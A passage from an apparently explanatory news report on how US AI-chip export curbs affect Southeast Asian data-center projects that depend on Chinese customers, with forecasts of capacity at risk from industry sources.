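Moonshot canceled its deal in Indonesia, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent began moving part of their Nvidia budgets to Chinese chips. These decisions are stronger signs of a lasting change than the shipping delays, although ByteDance hasn't decided how much of its budget to move.

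Nscale and other cloud companies with large Chinese customers can apply for a license, reduce the service or find new customers. If Chinese companies respond by selling subsidiaries or moving their head offices, the changes may not be visible for months, because these steps take much longer than canceling an order.

### Forecasts for the region's data centers

An unnamed source in Shanghai who used to manage a data center project in Malaysia gave the most pessimistic forecast. He told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity that companies have signed up for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". He said operators may have reserved large amounts of electricity, half of it meant for Chinese customers.

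His figure is therefore close to a worst case. Half the capacity would disappear only if the operators lost nearly all their expected Chinese customers and found almost nobody to replace them. Other customers would probably take some of the space if the operators could get licenses for the chips.

A better estimate is hard to make because nobody knows how much the region depends on China. According to Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand’s Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026), between 32 and 63 percent of Southeast Asia's data center capacity has links to China. Not all of this capacity is at risk, because many data centers store files or run online shops without using restricted chips.

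Industry sources told Mustaffa that data centers hosting social media and e-commerce would be less exposed. The rule's exemption for recommender systems could also help them. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, expects projects that depend heavily on Chinese customers to have the most trouble raising money. He thinks investors are still in the market but have become "more selective".
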